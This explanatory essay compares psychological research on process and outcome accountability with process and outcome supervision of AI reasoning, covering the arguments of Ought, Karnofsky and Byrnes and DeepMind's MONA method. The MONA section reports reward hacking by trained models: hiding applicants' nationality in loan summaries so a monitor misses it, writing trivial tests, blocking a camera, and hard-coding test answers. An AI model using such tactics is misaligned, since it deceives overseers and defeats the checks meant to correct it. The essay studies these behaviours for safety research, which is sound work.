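# What research on human accountability implies for supervising AI reasoning

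## What are process and outcome accountability, and what matches them in AI training?

Accountability means having to answer to someone else for what one does, as an employee answers to a manager. Psychologists, economists and scholars of public administration have studied how it affects people's judgment, with mixed results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists experiments in which accountability made people more careful with evidence and others in which it made them more defensive. The effect depends a good deal on whether people must justify how they reached a judgment or answer for how it turned out.

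AI developers face a similar choice. When they train a model to solve problems, they can reward the reasoning steps it writes, its final answer, or both. Decades of findings about people could guide AI training if the two choices are alike in substance, but could mislead if they are alike mostly in name. Finding out which is true requires exact definitions of the terms in both fields.

### Who answers to whom, and for what

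Psychologists generally define accountability as the expectation, explicit or implicit, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock gave this definition in 1999, and *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* repeats it. Because people expect to justify themselves, they adjust before anyone asks them to. According to the theory behind *Accountable for What?*, a study of decision-making by civil servants, people who are asked for reasons only after a decision look instead for arguments to defend what they have already done.

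Tetlock and Mellers restate the definition as a question that asks who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. Each part can vary separately, and small variations may matter. For example, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that changing one or two words can turn a polite request to explain one's conclusions into a categorical demand.

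Suppose a supervisor at an intelligence agency asks an analyst in January how likely a ceasefire is to collapse before the end of June. She writes a memo that weighs the evidence and puts the probability at 70 per cent. The supervisor is the audience she must answer to, and her next promotion depends on his opinion of her work. We have not yet specified what he will base that opinion on.

Under process accountability, he judges the memo, not the result. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce the standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued for such memos in 2007. Analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternative explanations. The last standard is accuracy, but only as far as the available information allows. If the memo meets these standards and the ceasefire then holds, the analyst keeps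 her good mark.

Under outcome accountability, the supervisor waits until July, looks up whether the ceasefire collapsed, and scores the analyst's 70 per cent forecast against what happened. How the analyst arrived at the figure does not affect the score. A single forecast is a poor test, because a ceasefire with a true 70 per cent chance of collapsing still holds three times in ten. Tetlock and Mellers observe that a long run of forecasts protects analysts who have had bad luck and protects policy makers from analysts who were just lucky.

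They also put the difference into a small pay model from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Let *y* be the value of the analyst's output, *a* her effort and *e* everything outside her control:

y = a + e

Her pay *w* is a fixed salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b* for each unit of output:

w = s + b × y

Under process accountability, *b* is zero. She earns a salary for following the standards, and chance does not affect it. Raising *b* ties her pay to her results, and therefore also to *e*. The model assumes that someone can measure *y* without bias, which Tetlock and Mellers say nobody can do for intelligence analysis.

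Under mixed accountability, also called hybrid accountability in the experimental literature, the supervisor judges both the memo and the forecast. He might give half the mark to each, so that a good forecast can make up for a sloppy memo. Or he might require the memo to meet the standards however good the forecast is. Some banks treat their traders this way under a scheme called risk-adjusted return on capital: traders profit from being right as long as they stay within the firm's risk limits, and they can lose their jobs for making too much money outside those limits. Patil and colleagues regard most real accountability systems as mixtures that lean towards process or outcome, with weights that change depending on the task.

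### Tight and loose process accountability

An agency that judges the memo can specify the analyst's process in more or less detail. At one extreme, it prescribes each step. The analyst fills in a form by naming the sources, grading each one, and using a fixed table to convert the grades into a probability, and a clerk could check her work. At the other extreme, she knows only that she will have to explain herself to someone, without knowing who that reader is or what they believe. The 2007 standards fall between these extremes, because they require her to consider alternatives but leave her to work out how.

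*Accountable for What?* arranges the rules that bind civil servants on the same scale, from specific rules through loosely defined standards to no predefined standard. The theory it tests predicts that people who know what their audience expects will quickly adopt a position the audience will accept, while people who do not know will think harder about possible objections.

How widely a finding applies depends on where the study sits on this line. Patil and colleagues point out that the great majority of laboratory experiments on process accountability sit at the loose end, because participants did not know what their evaluators counted as a good procedure. Organizations usually spell this out. A benefit that appears when people must justify themselves to a reader whose standards they don't know may therefore shrink or reverse when they must satisfy a checklist. Training an AI system on its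 reasoning steps is usually more like the checklist.

### How a score trains a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict enormous quantities of existing text. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

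Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. The score is called the reward, and the human or model that assigns it is the grader, although a short program can grade simple arithmetic. The method is older than language models and is also used outside them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, covers video games and drone networks before models that reason.

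Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, ran the whole procedure on a small scale. They used a language model with about half a billion weights and 8,792 school word problems with worked solutions. The model wrote five attempts at each training problem. A program scored every attempt, and a learning algorithm then adjusted the weights to make text like the better-scoring attempts more probable. Training repeated this for 580 steps. The only feedback used to adjust the weights was the numeric scores, with no explanation of what was wrong with an attempt.

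### The two reward formulas

Outcome supervision trains an AI system on whether its final result is right or good. For problems with a checkable answer, the reward is

R_outcome = 1 if the grader verifies the final answer, and 0 otherwise.

Palandye and colleagues verify an answer by checking that it is within 0.00001 of the reference answer. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, uses the example of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to explain that this kind of reward is appealing because it is easy to compute and reliable. However, it gives a single number for the whole text, with no direct information about which steps helped.

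Process supervision trains a system on judgments of its reasoning steps or proposed actions. For reasoning steps, the reward is either the sum of the step scores or the share of steps that the grader judges sound:

R_process = number of sound steps ÷ number of steps.

A problem that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show being graded makes the difference concrete. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A sound solution might take five steps:

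1. call the numerator x, so that the denominator is 3x − 7;
2. write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5;
3. cross-multiply to 5x = 2(3x − 7);
4. expand to 5x = 6x − 14;
5. conclude that x = 14.

Suppose a model slips at the fourth step, writes 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x = 7. The outcome reward is 0, and the process reward is 0.6 because three of the five steps were sound. Suppose another attempt contains the same slip but ends with x = 14, which does not follow from the line above it. Like the analyst whose muddled memo ended in a lucky forecast, this attempt gets the full outcome reward of 1. A grader who checks whether each line follows from the last still gives it 0.6. A program that only matches each line's number against the reference solution, like the one in Palandye and colleagues' experiment, would accept the last line and give 0.8.

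Scoring a solution by the sum of its sound steps favours long solutions, because each extra sound step raises the score. The share of steps that are sound is less affected by length, though a model can still raise it by padding a flawed solution with easy, correct steps. Palandye and colleagues add a penalty when a solution is more than one and a half times as long as the reference. Lightman and colleagues use a stricter score. They multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 give about 0.08.

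Scoring steps requires someone or something that can tell a sound step from an unsound one. Where reference solutions exist, a program can check steps against them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and collected 800,000 such labels. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning. They used its scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning, so their results concern the quality of the grader more than the effect of being graded. *VeriGate* (2026), which does train with step scores, cautions that a process reward model is itself learned from examples and, unlike a check of the final answer, can be biased or badly calibrated.

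Researchers distinguish process from outcome supervision in slightly different ways. Lightman and colleagues classify supervision by the source of the training label. Their outcome reward model reads the entire solution but learns only from whether the final answer was right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classifies it by what the grader scores, and counts any single score for a complete response as an outcome score, including one that represents human preference. By that definition, a reader who lowers an essay's overall grade because its argument is poor gives outcome feedback. Here, outcome supervision has the narrower meaning, in which only the result counts.

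The AI counterpart of mixed accountability is a weighted average, which Palandye and colleagues write as

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on process. At λ = 0.5 the model is in the position of the analyst whose supervisor gives half the mark to the memo and half to the forecast.

These examples also show where AI training falls between tight and loose process accountability. Matching each step against a reference calculation is about as tight as it gets. Lightman and colleagues left more room for judgement by instructing their labellers to approve steps that are correct and reasonable. That is still far tighter than accountability to an unknown reader whose views are also unknown, and over many rounds of training the scores reveal even an unwritten standard.

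### Matching the parts

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, divides accountability into five elements: an actor, a forum that the actor answers to, standards, a process of explanation, and implications. Accountability requires all five. "Process" here means the procedure for calling the actor to explain, which outcome accountability can also have. Work of this kind is usually about how AI systems and the people behind them can answer to users and the public. The comparison with training uses the same five elements for a narrower purpose, with the model in the analyst's role and the grader in the supervisor's.

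| Element | Human accountability | AI training | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Accountable person (the analyst) | Model | Well enough to start from |
| To whom | Audience (the supervisor) | Grader | Under strain: graders may not recognise good reasoning |
| With what explanation | Justification (the memo) | Chain of thought | Under strain: the text may not report what produced the answer |
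| By what standard | Professional standard (the agency's rules for memos) | Rubric, meaning written scoring instructions, or a reference solution | Well enough to start from |
| With what consequences | Sanction (promotion, pay, dismissal) | Weight update | Under strain: training may push harder than any employer |

The point in the justification row already affects how researchers test models. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scores the reasoning a model writes before a verdict separately from the justification it writes afterwards, because earlier studies found that chains of thought do not reliably reflect what caused the answer. In the analyst's case, an inspector would read her working notes as well as her memo, but still could not be sure that the notes were complete.

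The two sides of the last row share a purpose. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes reward and punishment as tools for steering an actor towards good behaviour in future, and a weight update does the same for a model. But the analyst writes a more careful memo in January because she foresees a conversation in July, whereas a weight update changes the model directly, without requiring foresight. So when psychologists explain an effect of accountability by what people anticipate, such as embarrassment or a hostile question, the explanation does not necessarily apply to a model, even if it behaves similarly.

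### Three practices under one name

"Process supervision" has more than one meaning in AI, and the formulas above cover only step scoring. In step scoring, developers train a model on a grader's judgments of each step of its reasoning. In decomposition, developers build a system out of small subtasks that people can understand and check one by one, so that no part depends on a long stretch of opaque computation. In advance approval, a grader rewards or rejects a model's proposed action before anyone knows its result. Advocates of advance approval compare it with how human institutions work.

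At the analyst's agency, a supervisor using step scoring would mark her memo paragraph by paragraph. Under decomposition, he would split the ceasefire question among several people, with one on troop movements and another on the two sides' finances, and check each piece. Under advance approval, he would approve her recommendation in January, without waiting for June. Step scoring and advance approval supply a training signal, but a system built by decomposition need not involve any training on scores. A supervisor who gives advance approval can still care about results. He may approve the recommendation because he expects it to turn out well, but he has to decide before he can find out.

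## How have advocates of process supervision argued from human institutions?

Advocates of process supervision have drawn on engineering, coaching and management to argue that developers should judge an AI system's work before they know how it turns out. They rely more on experience and intuition than on research into human accountability. Some of their comparisons concern how people learn to trust a product, and others concern how a worker behaves under a supervisor. The main objection applies only to the comparisons with workers.

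### Trusting a result because of the reasoning behind it

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued that supervising process is better than supervising outcomes. They began with things people trust without having seen results for similar cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Programmers expect a program to behave as intended because they can reason about what each line does. Archaeologists cannot check the age of the first stone tools against a known answer, so they estimate it from the surrounding layer of sediment, which they date using iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field at the time.

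They want AI systems to earn trust in the same way, by breaking work into smaller steps. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one is a randomised trial, whether its participants resemble her, and how likely it is to be biased. She would discard the studies that fail these checks and summarise the rest. Developers could train a model on each of these tasks separately, using human demonstrations and feedback, without finding out whether the supplements helped.

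The advocates' example closest to an institution is an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on the returns from past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so that it learns to recommend actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine each one thoroughly. As a compromise, a predictor of long-term results could choose among several actions that look about equally good in advance.

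Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that judging in foresight works for questions whose answers take decades to arrive, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, and gives the system no outcome measure to game. They expect that a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to a high score.

The essay offers examples and an argument but cites no experiments on accountability. By its own account, it contains almost no new ideas, and it gives most of the credit to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, two AI safety researchers. Its examples also depend on outcomes more than they appear to. Engineers understand a telescope's modules partly because they have tested them, and programmers run their programs. The examples therefore support trusting an untested whole if its parts have been tested.

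Ought also concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on final results replaced systems built from understandable parts. It suggests that process-based systems could nevertheless resist this trend, because a component that checks proposed changes would reject any that made the system harder to understand. A reader commenting on Ought's post asked why the people maintaining a commercial system would include such a check when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. The reader thought cost was a better reason to hope that process-based systems would last, since many users can share one general-purpose component.

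### Coaches, auditors and approving overseers

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) compares process supervision to coaching. A person can learn a task by trial and error, but Anthropic argues that it is often better for an expert to coach the learner on method, with little regard for whether the learner wins practice rounds. A model trained this way would have to justify each step to people, so they would continue to understand what it was doing. It would get no reward for succeeding in ways people couldn't understand, and its graders would mark down steps such as deceiving people or acquiring resources. Anthropic said these advantages hold "at least on a conceptual level" and offered no experiment. It thought the approach might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human-level abilities.

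The comparison depends on what the coach knows. A tennis coach can ignore the score in practice because she has watched many players and learned from their results which strokes win matches. The comparison is less reassuring once the pupil is better than the coach, and Anthropic hoped process supervision would still work in that case.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, proposed a version that resembles a random audit. Holden Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and based the post heavily on conversations with Christiano and two other researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. He later described the procedure in more detail. The AI proposes a step, which usually goes ahead. With a small probability, auditors stop and ask the AI for alternative steps, question its reasoning closely, and rate the options without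 knowing how any would turn out. Only these ratings change the model's weights.

Karnofsky claims less for process supervision than Ought does for decomposition. His argument doesn't depend on seeing what happens inside a step, and he says the benefit is "pretty much just" that developers avoid reinforcing dangerous behaviour. A model that got a better result by secretly breaking a rule would not be rewarded for that result.

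Karnofsky drew on his experience of institutions when the researcher John Wentworth suggested that grant-makers know how hard it is to evaluate other people's work. He answered that Open Philanthropy could hire security experts and tell whether they were improving its security. He also thought it could assess well, though imperfectly, whether the animal welfare groups it funded were changing which standards companies follow. These reports are first-hand, but they are mostly about recognising results, and his proposal requires auditors to judge steps without seeing results.

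*Response to Holden’s alignment plan* objects that Karnofsky's tools are too similar to those people have already used to build human institutions, few of which reduce the risk of human extinction. Similarity to existing institutions is a reason to favor a method only for readers who think those institutions work well.

The idea behind several of these proposals dates back to at least 2014, when Christiano described "approval-directed" agents. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, and has no other goal.

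A numerical example from the discussion of the proposal shows why Arthur has little reason to manipulate Hugh. Suppose that doing X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that he always rates Y 0.1 higher than X. Even if Arthur expects to do X, and so expects inflated ratings, he still expects Hugh to rate Y higher, so he does Y.

Christiano made his case with a thought experiment about one overseer. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that no one can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it. Christiano acknowledged that refusing would mean permanently giving up a large range of things the AI could do.

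### Why a supervised model is unlike an employee

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the obvious human comparison for Karnofsky's AI, an employee whose manager occasionally checks her work, is misleading. He reached this view after a long online exchange in which Karnofsky corrected his first understanding of the proposal. He asks readers to put themselves in the AI's position.

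Someone could work on a project without caring whether it succeeds, and care only about how their next step would look to their boss in an audit. Byrnes compares this to believing, while writing each email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge at the gates of heaven whether sending it seemed right for the project. When the world doesn't end, they start another email and believe the same thing again.

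Under Karnofsky's scheme, training gives the model no reason to consider what happens after it acts, except to the extent that the auditor predicts it. Every employee has reasons to do so, even a lazy or corrupt one. She knows that she will meet her manager next week and have a performance review in two months. If she emails a supplier, the supplier may write back, and she will have to deal with the reply. The intelligence analyst who forecasts a ceasefire will still be working at her agency in July, when everyone knows whether the ceasefire held, even if the agency marks only her memo.

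According to Byrnes, this difference makes projects much harder to finish under the scheme. An indifferent employee who has to keep her work legible may still finish the project. An AI that optimises each step for the auditor's approval finishes only if the auditor can pick out the step that advances the project from many that look similar, and auditors usually lack the context to do that. In his example, an AI designing a laser sensor for cars says it is unsure about the legal limits on laser pulses and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. A human engineer who said this would probably be unsure, but the AI would say it whenever it was the best-scoring proposal, whether or not it already knew the answer.

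Safety researchers call the performance that a developer gives up for safety the "alignment tax". Byrnes thinks this tax could be so high for very capable systems that they achieve nothing significant. His claim assumes that future AI will learn much as a human brain does within a lifetime, and he says the tax on present systems might be zero. He also worries that his complaints have good answers. He agrees that the scheme solves the narrow problem it addresses, because developers cannot accidentally reward an AI for grabbing a little power along the way if no training signal depends on real-world events.

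The same question came up in an earlier discussion of OpenAI's 2023 "superalignment" plan, which was to use AI systems to help make much more capable ones safe. One commentator agreed that requiring a supervisor to understand everything is a huge drawback, but said that people accept it all the time. He estimated that managing people this way plausibly wastes most of the potential of many of the most capable, and said that organizations often decide the alternative is worse. Byrnes answered that he had never heard of a manager and a subordinate who worked the way process-based supervision is supposed to work. Another participant suggested that process-based supervision might be more like marking a mathematics test, where the student has to show how she reached the answer.

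The commentator claims that supervisors forbid things they cannot evaluate and lose good work as a result. Byrnes's reply does not refute this. His claim is about the subordinate, whose motives have no human counterpart. Marking a test avoids his objection only because a teacher can check every line and nothing else depends on what the student does next. Neither condition holds in a long engineering project.

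### How MONA puts the idea into practice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into a training method, which they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and tested it in *MONA* (2025). When Byrnes asked in the discussion of their blog post whether this was the idea he had criticised, one of the researchers said yes and traced the idea to Christiano.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. In the multi-step form, an early action sets up a later payoff, and neither action is enough alone. For a task with several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that step *i* leads to the highest total of

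r_i + expected value of (r_(i+1) + r_(i+2) + … + r_T),

where *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the last step. (The full formula can also give later rewards less weight.) An action can therefore earn credit for what it makes possible later. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with a judgment:

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. "Myopic" refers to the optimization, which ignores later rewards. "Non-myopic" refers to the approval, which looks ahead. The overseer may study the action for as long as she likes, or ask other people to forecast its effects. She must not use what actually happened after the action.

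For example, in one experiment a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed artificial loan applications in two steps. Gemini first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of it. Gemini then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

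Suppose a correct decision gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. An honest summary leads to an average reward of about 0.7, while one that hides a clue to nationality without alerting the monitor leads to about 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the second summary for the extra 0.3, which strengthens the habit of hiding clues. MONA gives both summaries the same score because the monitor penalises neither, so it doesn't reinforce the habit.

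Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions became nearly perfect, although the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, so nationality had been driving its decisions. In one case the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably when she was Welsh but emphasised how little she had left over when she was English. The MONA model scored about 70 per cent, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect it. The researchers ran the training five times for each method.

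In another experiment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Across ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

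The last experiment used a grid world with a camera pointed at a hole. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent that blocked the camera could score with both blocks. A fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over longer horizons did. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizon it still did the task without cheating.

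The researchers gave both methods the same step-by-step rewards, but only MONA stopped later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. The experiments therefore show what happens when training credits a step with the results of later steps, even though someone is also grading the step itself. They don't compare process feedback with outcome feedback.

### What the results leave open

MONA does not address cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the test inputs and returned the expected answer for each. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. They also proved that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its own approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is. Byrnes had made the same point about auditors.

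In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast (2025), David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, discussed why the method had worked in the programming experiment. Filan pointed out that if the grader rewarded only correctness, easy tests would score as well as thorough ones, so MONA would give the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner agreed that the automatic grader probably slightly favored thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. He thought the grader was a fair stand-in for a human who finds trivial tests odd without knowing why. If so, MONA works when the overseer at least slightly prefers honest work to the first step of a scheme.

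Filan also raised an objection by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. An overseer decides whether to approve a step by imagining where it will lead, and she can be wrong. If an AI is writing a book, she might approve the first paragraph because she expects a bestseller, without foreseeing that the book will be propaganda for AI. The model would then be rewarded for starting a long plan that she would reject if she understood it.

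In another experiment that bears directly on the comparison with management, the researchers based the approval on a trial run. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and its success determined the score for the summary. The cheating returned, as the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and the fixed copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues also warn against some ways of using outside experts. If the overseer asked a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result, the traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

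The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They said it would reduce performance, because an agent trained this way cannot learn a brilliant strategy that no overseer can appreciate in advance. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that experts thought was a blunder until after the game. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah said that they had worked hard to make the cheating easy to produce and observe. In the comments, the team said that its core members had moved on to other work and that it hoped others would test the method on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat. AI safety researchers still refer to MONA, and a January 2026 post on reward-seeking models, *Fitness-Seekers*, links to the blog post, but the case for the method still rests mainly on these three small experiments.

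### Which comparisons survive

Byrnes's reply does not undermine the comparisons with telescopes, programs and archaeological dates, because no one in them is trying to please an auditor. They support building systems from parts that people understand. The loan experiment adds the condition that training must not reward a part for the success of the whole. The summary was readable and had a clear purpose, but it passed inspection while carrying hidden information. Ought had predicted something similar when it warned that optimising a system for one overall measure soon destroys the separate meaning of its parts.

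The example of the business adviser judged in foresight also supports a rule about when to grade, which is before the outcome is known. The trial-run experiment supports this rule, since cheating returned when approval depended on a result. But most organizations are less strict. A manager who approves a plan normally learns how it turned out, and her opinion of the person who proposed it changes accordingly.

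The comparison with a coach holds only for teaching. An expert can pass on methods that the pupil would be slow to find alone. But the pupil wants to win matches and will find out in the next one whether the coach was right. A MONA agent can get an immediate reward for results, but training doesn't credit an earlier step for a later win.

The comparison with an employee is the weakest. Managers do give up good work that they cannot evaluate, so the comparison can help developers see what they might lose through process supervision, but not how the model will behave. Karnofsky rejected a similar comparison, with an imagined person called Rose, because a person already has aims, whereas he was describing a kind of training meant to make dangerous aims less likely to arise.

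Byrnes's picture is also idealised, since it describes what training rewards and assumes that the model behaves accordingly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a myopically trained model can still plan ahead, because language models pick up planning habits from text by people who plan. Such a model may therefore fall somewhere between an employee and the figure at the gates of heaven. A volunteer in a one-hour experiment, who explains her judgment once to a stranger she will never meet again, is closer to that figure than any employee is.

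## What did laboratory experiments on accountable people find?

Psychologists have compared process and outcome accountability mainly in short experiments with university students. Before the task, researchers tell some participants that they will have to explain how they reached their judgments (process accountability) and others that only accuracy will count (outcome accountability). Participants who expected to explain themselves usually did better. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) knew of only one exception when they reviewed this work in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, an experiment on hiring in which process accountability made people more prone to a known bias. Their own experiments showed that the advantage depends on the task.

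### Giving up on a failing project

People who have put money or effort into a project often keep going after it starts to fail, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing it. Process accountability made decision makers more willing to abandon a losing course of action, and outcome accountability did not. Making bad results less threatening also reduced escalation, which suggests that outcome accountability failed to help because, for someone judged on results, stopping turns a possible loss into a certain one.

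Simonson and Staw thought that process accountability made people more alert to the evidence, but they did not measure this. Moser, Wolff and Soucek measured it in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. They recruited 93 students and analysed the data of 76. Each student played a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the student saw an inbox of five or six items, most of them bad news about the trainee, chose which to open, and decided whether to keep, dismiss or transfer him.

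One group read that a committee had selected Mayer, and another read that they had selected him themselves. A third group read that they had selected him and would have to explain the quality of their decision process to a committee of experts. This process accountability led students to drop Mayer sooner, but mainly in the later stages, once they had gathered enough information to defend the decision. It also made their choice of what to read more balanced, though this benefit faded as the scenario went on. Moser and colleagues think that spending time searching for information itself commits people to the project.

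Their design had no group that was accountable for outcomes. The instructions to the accountable group also told them to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments, so some of the effect may have come from that advice.

Other experiments show that answering to an audience can make escalation worse. Fox and Staw (1979) found that decision makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Process accountability also does not stop people from reacting to results. Tetlock and a co-author found that people accountable for their process put less money into investments that had nearly failed, and more into ones that had nearly succeeded, than people accountable only for results. This is not always an error, because a near miss can be real evidence about risk.

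The finding about failing projects is relevant to AI agents that work on long tasks. The simplest outcome reward gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so an agent that stops and reports that its approach is not working gets the same reward as one that carries on and fails. The agent therefore has no reason to stop while it has any chance of success. A grader could reward the decision to stop if they judged it on the evidence available at the time.

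### Stating probabilities

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, studied probability judgments. According to Patil and colleagues, participants in the process group expected an interview about how they made their judgments. The outcome group expected the researchers to compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

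The process group was better calibrated and more consistent. A person is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 30 per cent of ceasefires collapse, an analyst who gives every ceasefire a 30 per cent chance of collapsing is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which ceasefires are more likely to collapse.

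Process accountability also had a drawback in this study, because people who had to explain their method were more likely to use irrelevant information. They may have reasoned that an interviewer could ask about anything they had left out. A grader who rewards AI reasoning for being thorough could produce the same fault by teaching a model to discuss every fact in the question, whether or not it matters.

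Psychologists give two main explanations for the advantage of process accountability, and only one plausibly applies to AI. The first is that people judged on results become too anxious to think flexibly, while people judged on method feel safe as long as they follow a defensible procedure. A score can change a model's weights without any anxiety. The second is that process accountability directs attention to how to make a good judgment, whereas outcome accountability gives people only the goal of being right. Step scores do something similar for a model, because they show which part of an attempt was wrong.

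Outcome accountability can also lead people to abandon a method that works. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked participants to judge from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. They told participants that predicting honours for students with at least two A's would be right 70 per cent of the time. Participants whose evaluation and pay depended on accuracy departed from this rule more often than others, apparently hoping to beat it, and did worse.

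Patil and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because the same motive could lead people to a better method where the established one is inadequate. The comparison with AI is weak here. Trying a worse rule lowers a participant's final score, but a model in training can try thousands of departures and keep those that earn more reward. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the kind of experimenting that lowered these participants' scores.

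### Simple and complex predictions

In the first of the three experiments by de Langhe and colleagues, 131 undergraduates learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be among elderly customers. Each phone was blue or red, tall or wide, and had four or five buttons, which gives eight possible phones. The students saw each phone 15 times in a mixed order. Each time, they predicted its popularity on a scale from 0 to 8 and then saw the "actual" figure.

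The researchers told the process group that an interviewer would ask them to justify how they had made their predictions, and that their score would depend on the quality of the justification. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count. Everyone signed a form allowing the researchers to show their score to other participants and instructors.

For half the students, the features simply added up:

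popularity = 1 + 3 × c₁ + 2 × c₂ + 1 × c₃,

where each *c* is 1 if the phone has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. For the other half, the researchers transformed this score so that the effect of each feature depended on the others:

popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (additive score − 4)².

They added some random noise to both, and varied which feature had which weight. If blue is worth 3, tall 2 and a fifth button 1, the figures without the noise are:

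| Phone | Features add up | Features interact |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, tall, five buttons | 7 | 1.0 |
| Blue, tall, four buttons | 6 | 4.3 |
| Blue, wide, five buttons | 5 | 6.3 |
| Blue, wide, four buttons | 4 | 7.0 |
| Red, tall, five buttons | 4 | 7.0 |
| Red, tall, four buttons | 3 | 6.3 |
| Red, wide, five buttons | 2 | 4.3 |
| Red, wide, four buttons | 1 | 1.0 |

When each feature adds a fixed number of points to a phone's score, a blue phone always scores three points more than a red one with the same shape and buttons. A student who expects to justify her method can put this rule into words, test it on the next phone and correct it. Psychologists use the term cue abstraction for learning how much each feature is worth.

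When the features interact, no such rule exists. Being blue lowers the score of a tall phone with five buttons from 7 to 1, but raises the score of a wide phone with four buttons from 1 to 7. On average, blue and red phones are equally popular, and neither shape nor the number of buttons makes a difference. The student does better to remember individual phones and their scores, which psychologists call exemplar memory. When she prepares to explain herself, she has no rule to improve.

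The results fitted this account. The process group predicted more accurately than the outcome group when the features' effects added up, but the groups did not differ reliably when the features interacted. Students in the process group reported thinking more systematically in both tasks, scoring 3.82 on a five-point scale against 3.54 for the outcome group. Systematic thinking was associated with better predictions only in the additive task.

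A second experiment, with 87 students, found the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical error in the additive task was 2.46 for the process group and 2.73 for the outcome group. Process accountability helped students who did poorly on a short test of rule-spotting puzzles, but the kind of accountability made no difference for students who did well on it.

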